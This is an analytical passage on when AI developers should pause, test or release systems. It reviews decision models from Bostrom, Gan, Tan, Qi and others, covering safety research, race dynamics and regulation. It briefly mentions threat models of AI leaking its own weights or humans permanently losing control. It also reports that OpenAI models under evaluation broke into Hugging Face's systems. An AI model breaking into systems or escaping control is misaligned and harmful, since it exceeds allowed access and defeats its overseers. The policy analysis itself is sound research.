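To judge whether waiting will produce evidence, the analyst should ask what anyone would learn in six months if nobody scaled up or released anything new. A good answer would be a study whose results are due, a test that will be ready, or a slow effect of existing systems that people are already measuring. If nobody can give such an answer, the delay has no value as a source of evidence.

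Laboratory study is the best source of information where it works, because it exposes few people to harm, although it takes time. Gans argues that it works when the process under study is the same in the laboratory as outside, as with many drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from studying, but it may eventually give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short study could detect the discouragement and miss the later benefit. Short studies can also miss harms. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a brief test but still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

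If laboratory study is not enough, the analyst has to estimate how few users a trial needs and how much harm the trial itself could do. The failures OpenAI found in its long-running model appeared during limited staff use, so a check after that stage could catch them before the public had access. If a system might leak its own weights or help one person cause a catastrophe, limiting the number of users gives little protection, and the developer should rely on laboratory evidence even if it is worse.

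Timing a check is hardest when the evidence of harm comes only from wide use. A check before release will miss the harm, and a check after release helps only while the developer still has some control over the model. In this case, the developer should separate wide use from the irreversible step of publishing the weights. It can offer the model on its own computers, add users in stages, and decide whether to publish the weights after it has seen the results.

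Waiting for evidence from use does not work for every harm. Use of a hosted model reveals little about what people would do with the weights after removing the safeguards. The developer can study part of this in a laboratory by removing the safeguards itself and testing what the model can do. But it may learn how many people would misuse the model, and how inventively, only after publishing the weights, which no check can reverse. For that part of the risk, waiting for evidence from hosted use is pointless, and the developer has to decide from the laboratory results and its prior.

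## When to pause for testing and safety research

A pause can give testers time to find out how dangerous a system is and give researchers time to make it safer. Only the first benefit is value of information. Safety research can justify a pause even if nobody learns anything about the system, because the developer ends up releasing a safer version.

In the running example, the chance of danger is 5 percent, going ahead now is worth 4.5, and waiting shrinks all payoffs by a fifth. The table shows how the value of waiting depends on whether safety work does nothing or halves the danger, and on whether testers learn nothing or learn the truth.

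| During the wait | Testers learn nothing | Testers learn the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work does nothing | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Safety work halves the danger | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The 5.8 is 0.8 × (0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100), so safety work alone would justify this wait. But the two benefits overlap. Information adds 4.0 on its own and safety work adds 2.2, while together they add only 4.2, because both prevent mostly the same losses. An analyst who estimated them separately and added them up would get 6.2. (The overlap would be smaller if the tests also showed researchers what to repair.)

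A pause for testing can end when the result arrives, but a pause for safety research needs a rule for when to stop, because more research can always make the system a little safer.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a simple rule for when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as weighing the one-off risk of launching against the background risk that builds up while waiting for a safer launch, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that could end humanity's prospects.

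Let *q* be the probability that a launch today would go well, and let μ be the hazard of some other catastrophe, meaning its chance per year given that it has not happened yet. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by *q*. Waiting raises this chance as long as *q*'s annual percentage growth rate is greater than μ, so the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

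Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and μ is 0.1 percent. The first year of waiting raises *q* from 50 to 55 percent, which is a tenth more, at a cost of only 0.1 percent. Later years add less. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *r* (0.105 here), the rule is to launch when it reaches

μ / (μ + *r*),

which is about 0.9 percent. Getting there takes 38 years. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the rule would accept a launch risk of almost 9 percent, after about 17 years.

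This rule contains no tests. Everyone knows the risk at every date, so the whole value of waiting comes from making the system safer.

### Counting the people who die during the wait

Bostrom keeps this structure but measures the harm of waiting differently. He asks what would give people now alive the longest and best lives. For them the background hazard is much higher than 0.1 percent, because it includes their risk of dying from any cause.

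The simplest version assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

If people can also wait, the answer is much less extreme. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

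(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, this is 18.6 percent, about twenty times the figure from Binder's rule with a background hazard of 0.1 percent. The same formula gives the following waits, in years:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
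| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the model, a long wait is best only if the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon done, so the wait is short. If progress is very slow, most people now alive would die before it made much difference, so launching at once is best even at a risk of 50 percent.

Bostrom then makes the preferences more realistic by assuming that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that people dislike gambling with their lives. These assumptions change the waits somewhat, but the pattern stays the same.

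### Move quickly, then pause

So far safety research has advanced at a steady pace. Bostrom argues that it would speed up sharply once researchers had the actual system, because they could probe it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. Until then, they can work only on weaker systems and on theory. They would solve the easiest problems with the new system first, so progress would later slow.

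The model therefore divides time into phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI, which Bostrom does not define precisely) is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that, and has four parts:

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Total fall over this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
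| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | – |

The first 1.3 years almost halve the risk. At the slower rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains.

Assuming that AGI is ready today and part 2c has the slower rate, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching immediately if the risk is 1 percent, after 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, after 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and after 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. These dates fall where one part ends and the next begins, because in the model it is best to pause while research is fast and launch when it slows. The exact lengths therefore mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about how long each burst of progress would last, for which the paper has no data.

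Developers might also be able to bring AGI forward. Suppose it would normally arrive in ten years, a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and ordinary safety progress is 5 percent a year. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to wait the ten years and then pause for 3.6 months, which leaves a risk of 8.3 percent. If developers can speed up, the best plan is to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of 10.5 percent. The second plan brings the benefits nine years earlier but adds about two percentage points of risk. Bostrom sums up the advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

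### Adding tests

In all of these versions, people know the launch risk exactly. Bostrom's last model drops this assumption, so information about the risk has value again.

The risk of catastrophe starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Nobody knows which, and each is equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety research lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Testers run a new test each time the risk falls to 80 percent of its level at the last test. The probability of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time.

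If AGI is ready today, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. Bayes' rule then gives an average risk of 24 percent after a pass and 64 percent after a failure. That difference is large for one test, but it arises mostly because the test can distinguish very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a single result is weak evidence of which of the two is being tested.

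After each result, the decision-maker chooses whether to launch or keep waiting. Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from the end, so that each choice takes account of what later tests might show. The launch date therefore depends on the test results. The table compares this policy with the best fixed pause for someone who considers the same seven possibilities but runs no tests. "Progress" is the yearly fall in risk both before AGI and in part 2c. The third and fourth columns give the average wait with testing when the true starting risk is 1 percent and 99 percent, respectively.

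| Years until AGI | Progress | Wait if risk is 1% | Wait if risk is 99% | Average wait, without → with tests | Launch risk, without → with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.4 years | 8.9 years | 3.90 → 5.05 years | 22.9% → 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.6 years | 6.1 years | 6.30 → 4.23 years | 15.4% → 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.1 years | 5.5 years | 1.30 → 3.23 years | 20.2% → 17.3% | 1.31% |
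| 5 | 10% | 4.7 months | 5.6 years | 1.50 → 3.03 years | 15.1% → 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.1 months | 3.9 years | 1.30 → 2.05 years | 15.7% → 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9 months | 1.7 years | 1.30 → 1.09 years | 9.1% → 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.9 months | 1.3 years | 1.30 → 0.93 years | 9.4% → 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | None | 5.4 months | 0.30 → 0.25 years | 4.2% → 4.2% | 0.06% |

(The launch risks imply that work done before AGI has already lowered the seven starting levels by the time the pause begins.)

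Testing improves expected utility in every row, as Good's theorem predicts for free information, but it does not always make the launch safer. In the second row, testing shortens the average wait by two years and raises the launch risk by 1.5 points. Expected utility still improves because the launch comes early when the tests keep passing. A regulator who judged this testing programme only by launch risk would count it as a failure.

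The gains are small, partly because the tests are weak and rare. In the first row, the schedule allows only four tests in the first six years, at about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years. Tests in this model come only with safety progress, so new evidence arrives more slowly as research slows down. Bostrom also notes that real tests could direct research towards the worst problems, a benefit the model leaves out.

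### Whose interests count

Bostrom's results depend heavily on counting only people now alive. With a launch risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait in the simple version of his model is 9 years. Under Binder's rule, which counts only whether humanity survives, the best wait is 38 years with a background hazard of 0.1 percent. Critics have objected that the choice of whom to count largely determines the answer.

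Bostrom presents the paper as one part of a larger analysis and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He acknowledges that very long delays can be best from that point of view if they lower the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003. In reply to critics, he has said that the interests of existing people may be one component of a more plausible view, and that governments give little weight to people in the distant future. These are reasonable grounds for doing the calculation, but not for adopting its waiting times as policy. Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not support any particular policy.

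Existing people also care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue after them. Bostrom responds that older people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true for living relatives, but it does not address the wish for humanity to survive.

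Another objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is ready, and finds that pauses become longer, "but not dramatically so". In the first scenario, at a risk of 50 percent, the pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If people also discount the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3, it grows to 14.9 years. These increases are big for anyone planning a pause, and Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

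One criticism of the 97 percent figure is that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97 percent of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, so average life expectancy is a poor guide when the risk is very high, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

### What a month's pause is worth

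*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) spreads the danger of catastrophe over the whole period in which AI becomes more capable, whereas in Bostrom's model AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. Gan divides this danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, so it depends on how far capability advances. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues.

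In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. Nobody in the model learns whether a particular system is safe, so it covers only the second benefit of a pause, the reduction in hazard from safety research.

The value of a short pause follows in three steps:

1. Let *w* be the hazard per month of standing still with the current model. A month's pause adds about *w* to the total hazard.
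2. Let *m* be the knowledge gained in that month, measured so that a small *m* removes about that fraction of every later hazard.
3. Let *A* be the total hazard still ahead if development continues without the pause. The new knowledge removes about *mA* of it.

Pausing for the month is therefore worth *mA* − *w*. This is the same balance as in Binder's rule, except that the danger of waiting now comes from the current AI model. The formula assumes that after the pause the developer follows the same path it would have followed without one, only later.

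Gan's numerical scenario takes its main inputs from proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. That probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75.

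At the start, a month of research at the usual rate adds 0.086 of knowledge, and standing still has a hazard of only 0.002. The first month's pause is worth

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117,

which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Later pauses are worth less because the current model is more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. From month 15.9 the value is negative, so pausing for research at the usual rate would increase the risk.

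The value of pausing also depends on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, the first month is worth 0.255, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all of its computing power to serve customers, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

Without a measurement of how productive safety research is, Gan chose 0.117 to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a system of risk limits would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan represents that system as a 12-month pause at the start. The scenario therefore assumes the effectiveness of such a pause, and the 0.117 is not independent evidence that pausing works. The scenario can still be used to see how the value changes with timing.

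### When a later pause is better

To compare starting dates, Gan fixes the length of the pause at 12 months and moves research computing to safety work during it. In the baseline, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge fully protects later models. Under these assumptions, pausing at the start is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If the same pause starts in month 9.2, Gan's formulas give a chance of about 24 percent.

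Two changes could favor waiting. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained on early models might fade as models change.

| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Risk after pausing at the start | Risk after the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
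| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Neither change alone makes much difference in this scenario. Capability grows slowly at first, so safety research is only about 22 percent more productive by month 9.2, though it eventually becomes three times as productive. If knowledge never fades, a pause at the start already removes 89 percent of the final model's hazard. Waiting until month 9.2 would raise this to 93 percent, too little to make up for leaving the first nine months unprotected and pausing with a more dangerous model.

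When half of early knowledge fades, a pause at the start removes only 67 percent of the final hazard. A pause in month 9.2 removes 79 percent, because research is more productive by then and its results have less time to go out of date. That improvement justifies waiting, although overall risk falls by only three points more than with an immediate pause. In this scenario, pausing in the wrong month would be a much smaller mistake than not pausing at all.

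All of this assumes that the developer resumes at its old pace. But its computing power would have grown during the pause, and it might use all of that power to catch up. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would then lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing, because the developer would spend less time with each dangerous model. This result depends on the assumption that a rushed step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing makes each step riskier, catching up could cancel or reverse the benefit, which is one of the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire.

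### Limiting the danger in any one month

A regulator may also want to limit the hazard in each month. Such a limit can change the best time to pause, because a pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the limit.

For the last row of the table, suppose the hazard may not exceed 0.15 a month and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. This ceiling is very permissive, since a month at 0.15 would carry a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. A pause that starts before month 13.5 fails because research is less productive that early and its benefit partly fades by the end, so 12 months of it cannot keep the final models under the ceiling. A pause that starts after month 15.8 fails because the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. The best remaining start date is month 13.5, compared with month 9.2 without the ceiling.

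Pausing in month 13.5 leaves a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 27 percent for pausing in month 9.2. So in this case the ceiling increases the total risk over the whole period, even though it lowers the risk in the worst month. A regulator who cares about total risk could instead set a budget for it, as Gan suggests.

Gan's main scenario has a much stricter ceiling of 0.049 a month, with the same 12-month limit on delay. Whether a regulator can promise to meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit protects against not knowing how dangerous a technology is, whereas Gan's regulator is unsure how quickly research can make it safer. Gan measures research productivity as a multiple of the value the scenario assumes, and finds two bounds.

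**If the productivity of safety research is below about 0.57, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.** Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 4.05 units of knowledge, which would take 17.2 months with all computing power on safety research and a productivity of 1. The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay, so productivity must be at least 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57, to finish in time.

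At 0.69 or above, Gan can describe a policy that works. The developer spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy must also account for step hazard, which raises the knowledge required to 4.74 units.

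The answer is unsettled between 0.57 and 0.69. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, with no service for the first 30 months.

Here the valuable information is about safety research rather than any one system. A regulator who could rule out a productivity below 1 for safety research could allow a policy that costs customers 4.1 percent instead of 13 percent. Studies of how much safety research reduces danger, and how well its results carry over to stronger models, could therefore save a great deal.

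Gan calls the scenario's inputs judgments rather than estimates. Other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far below 75 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan shows that the two bounds stay the same at lower probabilities, but only if the ceiling becomes proportionally stricter. With the ceiling held at 0.049 and research as productive as before, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe would lower the first bound from 0.57 to about 0.35. Because the bounds depend on these inputs, the method for calculating them is more useful than the specific values would be in a law.

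### Why Bostrom pauses late and Gan pauses early

The two models disagree about timing because of a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Bostrom | Gan's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| When AI can cause a catastrophe | Only at launch | Throughout development |
| Danger from a finished system during a pause | None from the system itself | High, and higher for stronger models |
| Productivity of safety research | Jumps when AGI is ready, then declines | Constant |
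| Cost of delay | Deaths and postponed benefits, weighed against the risk | Limited to 12 months and kept separate from the risk |

The first row matters most. If all the danger comes at launch, safety research protects against all of it no matter when the research is done, so the best time to pause is when research is most productive. Bostrom's assumptions strongly favor pausing when AGI is ready, because safety progress then becomes 11 to 23 times faster, measured as continuous rates. Gan considers at most a threefold increase. In Gan's model, a late pause does not protect against earlier hazards, and in the baseline the delay does not benefit research.

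The last row shows why Bostrom also wants to move quickly until AGI arrives. Each year before then means more deaths and only slow progress on safety. Gan compares pauses of equal length, so a year of delay does the same harm whenever it comes.

Research done before AGI permanently lowers the launch risk in Bostrom's model, as it does in Gan's baseline, so Bostrom's case for a late pause does not depend on knowledge fading.

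A finished AI system can be dangerous even before it is released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still undergoing evaluation. In one variation, Bostrom models a more dangerous pause by doubling the death rate once AGI is ready. In the first scenario, at a risk of 20 percent, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under 7 months.

A developer can also reduce this danger by measures such as running fewer copies of the model and cutting off their internet access. If such measures removed 90 percent of the hazard of standing still in Gan's baseline, a month's pause for research at the usual rate would remain worthwhile until about month 17.5 instead of 15.9. The developer has to have these measures in place before the pause begins.

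## How competition between developers changes the value of waiting

Bostrom's and Gan's models of pausing each have a single decision-maker, so nobody else can take the market or cause a disaster during the pause. A developer with rivals has to account for both risks.

In the running example, waiting to learn the truth is worth 7.6 and going ahead now is worth 4.5, so the option to wait is worth 3.1. Suppose a rival may release a similar, unchecked system during the wait and take the whole market. The developer counts the full loss of 100 whoever causes it, so a release by the rival leaves it with no gain and an expected loss of 5. If the chance of such a release is ρ, waiting is worth

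7.6(1 − ρ) − 5ρ = 7.6 − 12.6ρ.

Once ρ exceeds about 25 percent, the developer should go ahead now.

If the rival releases first, society loses much less than the developer does, because users benefit from either company's system. The rival's unchecked release is worth 4.5 to society, the same as the developer's would have been.

| Chance that a rival releases during the wait | Option value to the developer | Option value to society |
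|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.6 |

The gap comes entirely from the market the developer would lose.

Competition also lowers the value of a check that takes no time. The first check from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, is worth 3.05 to a developer without rivals. If there is a probability ρ that a rival would release a similar system anyway, stopping prevents only a share 1 − ρ of the loss. The check is worth 4(1 − ρ) − 0.95 to the developer, which reaches zero when ρ is 76 percent. At that point it is still worth about 0.7 to society, because the rival's users can still get the system's benefit when a false alarm stops the developer.

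### Two firms with the same choice

Now both firms choose whether to release or wait. Their systems are either both safe or both dangerous, and each firm would bear half of the loss of 100. If they release together, they split the gain of 10, but a firm that releases alone takes all of it. If both wait, they learn whether the systems are safe and split the 7.6. The table gives one firm's expected value.

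| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.8 | −2.5 |
| Release now | 7.0 | 2.25 |

Each firm does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and get 2.25 each. If both waited for the check, each would get 3.8, so a rule that made both wait would raise each firm's payoff by 1.55. If the rule bound only one firm, that firm would get −2.5, its rival would get 7.0, and society would face the same danger as when both release.

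The trap depends on how much of the market the first firm wins. If that share is less than about 66 percent, a firm that expects its rival to wait should wait too.

A larger possible loss can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the loss is 300 instead of 100. If the rival waits, releasing is then worth 2.0 and waiting 3.8, so the firm should wait. But if the rival releases, releasing is worth −2.75 and waiting −7.5, so the firm should still release. The firms could therefore both wait or both release, depending on what each expects the other to do.

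### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race to AGI in which the danger does not deter anyone. The model, first circulated in December 2025, has two players. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

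leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. The loss *D* does not affect this comparison because a player suffers it in either role.

Suppose the system is 95 percent likely to be safe, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. A player will then deploy for any prize above 1.05, even though the player's expected value from deploying is positive only above 6.3. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it: if *D* is 1,000, the region runs from 1.05 to 53.7. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait unless the prize exceeded 11.6 in the first case and 106 in the second.

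This result assumes that the rival would otherwise deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. Neither payoff includes the possibility that everyone waits, although Tan presents the model as one of real options. The loss matters again if the rival would be safer, for example because it would deploy after another year of research. Tan's formula for players with different safety levels adds *D* times the difference in their chances of success to the advantage of leading. With a prize of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a rival that is 2 percentage points safer, leading is worth 11.5 less than following. A player that believes it is safer than its rival has more reason to hurry as *D* grows.

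One of Tan's remedies is a deposit that the leader forfeits by deploying an unsafe system. To make the leader as careful as the planner, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, or 200 in the example, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the damage from global ruin. But this figure assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. Elsewhere Tan describes a deposit that the leader loses for deploying without independent certification, whatever the outcome. A deposit of 10 would then be enough, so the penalty for skipping a check can be much smaller than the harm the check is meant to prevent. A player outside the scheme would still deploy for any prize above 1.05.

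Tan's other main remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 45 percent of it would have the same effect as the deposit.

### When firms can see what their rivals are doing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the danger of a disaster can lead racing firms to hold back if they can observe and respond to each other. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the maximum speed of development. If the more capable system gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

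The outcome depends on the hazard of racing:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms race, and they cannot sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, keeping pace is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.34. Even so, a firm that is slightly ahead should not slow down if its rival will always race, because it would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety.

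The stage at which models are checked matters because a firm can race in secret with models it has not released. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that races unseen for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. In the middle range of hazard, firms can therefore keep pace with safety only if rivals would notice racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Checking models before staff use them, and letting rivals see the results, could then support restraint even if the checks never stopped a model.

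Tan predicts that monitoring will help calm a race while deployment is far off, but that a player who learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game was highly simplified, so it is weak evidence about what a company would do.

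Rivals and regulators may also learn least just before a major release. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm with two real options: a cheap, reversible patch and a costly pivot that is harder to reverse, such as a new base model. The firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, patches when that state falls to a lower limit, and pivots when it reaches an upper limit. The firm also decides how often to publish performance and safety results.

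If the firm can change its publication schedule easily enough, it openly stops publishing briefly around each limit. This keeps public opinion from jumping just as the firm is about to act. Buhai therefore predicts that published results will become rarer and less varied before a major release, then arrive in a burst. The proofs apply to very short silences, so they do not show how long a real one would last.

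If the prediction is right, a regulator who relies on published results will have the most outdated evidence just before the step that is hardest to undo. Requiring all developers to report at fixed intervals would close this gap. The model has no rival developer, so it does not cover how competitors would react when a developer stops publishing. In a race, they might take it as a sign that a release is close and hurry their own.

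### Standards, delays, promises and taxes

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares four policies for a race between two firms. Each firm's system improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better system does less harm. The first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, but two competing firms each try to release just before the other, and both end up releasing at 0.38.

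The table shows quality as a share of the maximum. Welfare is the benefit to users minus the harm to society.

| Policy | Release time | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Safety tax | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Best minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19, as Qi reports it | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
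| Mandatory delay of 0.19, corrected | 0.57 | 32% | −0.58 |

The standard is a check that both firms must pass, so neither gains by hurrying. It performs best partly because Qi assumes the regulator can measure quality exactly and set the ideal level. Commitments do almost as well, but only if someone can detect and punish a breach, since a firm that releases just before its rival gets 70 percent of the market instead of 50. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause when safety measures lagged behind. The tax makes firms pay for the harm they cause but doesn't remove the reward for being first, so they still release too early.

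Qi argues that a mandatory delay makes released systems worse. A firm cannot change its model during a regulatory review, so Qi argues that firms will submit their models earlier to avoid falling behind competitors, and will release less finished systems on the same date as before.

The equations do not support this, because a delay that is equal for both firms reduces the value of leading and following by the same proportion. Firms would still submit at 0.38, then release the same model at 0.57, and the delay would do almost nothing.

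A delay can lower quality if something outside the rule fixes the release date. Suppose a foreign competitor that the rule does not cover will release at 0.38. To match this date, a firm has to submit its model by 0.19, when its quality is only 17 percent. If it gives up the lead instead, no regulator will have reviewed the first system on the market.

Qi suggests that a delay would improve quality if firms could keep working during it. But a firm could then declare an unfinished model complete at 0.19 and keep improving it until 0.38. A waiting period therefore has to start from an event the regulator can verify, such as the end of a training run.

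The effect of leaving firms outside a standard depends on how many are left out. If one of two firms is outside, it knows that its rival cannot release before time 2.64, so it no longer has to hurry, and Qi's payoffs imply that it would wait until 2.40. If two of three firms are outside, they race each other and release at about 0.17, as they would with no standard.

This is too optimistic about a single outsider if its system is dangerous in ways that more development does not fix. In Qi's model a better system is always safer, but a more capable frontier model may be able to do more harm.

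### How much one careful developer can achieve

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race riskier, because firms move resources from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. As in Tan's model, staying out would not protect them from a rival's catastrophe. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, adds that one firm's credible commitment to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. It also says that companies might sincerely ask for binding industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to cut corners.

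*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab's restraint would reduce the risk of catastrophe in a scenario with three competing labs. When the labs race, they spend half of their computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would cut that share to 0.06 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If only one lab made the cut, the other two would reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as under the common rule.

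In the same model, a racing lab would skip some checks that would be worth running under a common rule. Suppose a month-long check at all three labs would lower the total hazard by 0.02. A lab that runs the check alone gets a third of that reduction, about 0.007. But the month lowers its expected value by 0.25 percent through delay and another 2.5 percent through a lower chance of winning the market. It would run the check alone only if running it at all three labs lowered the hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind the others, so a total reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the check.

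These figures depend heavily on the scenario. Gan chose the strength of competition so that labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and a different choice would change the 0.083 figure. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, that figure falls to 0.017, which is still about seven times the level under a common rule.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would offset part of this improvement by raising their share for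 capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

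## Working with poor estimates and unreliable tests

The comparison of stages used exact figures for the prior, the loss, the two error rates and the remaining control. A real analyst has rough estimates of some of these and almost no data on others.

Estimates of the prior rest mostly on judgement because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. The estimates from experts and superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* differed almost seventyfold. There is also no agreement on how much danger to accept. Aviation has a standard of one failure in a billion, but according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and many of AI's new uses have no accident history to derive one from.

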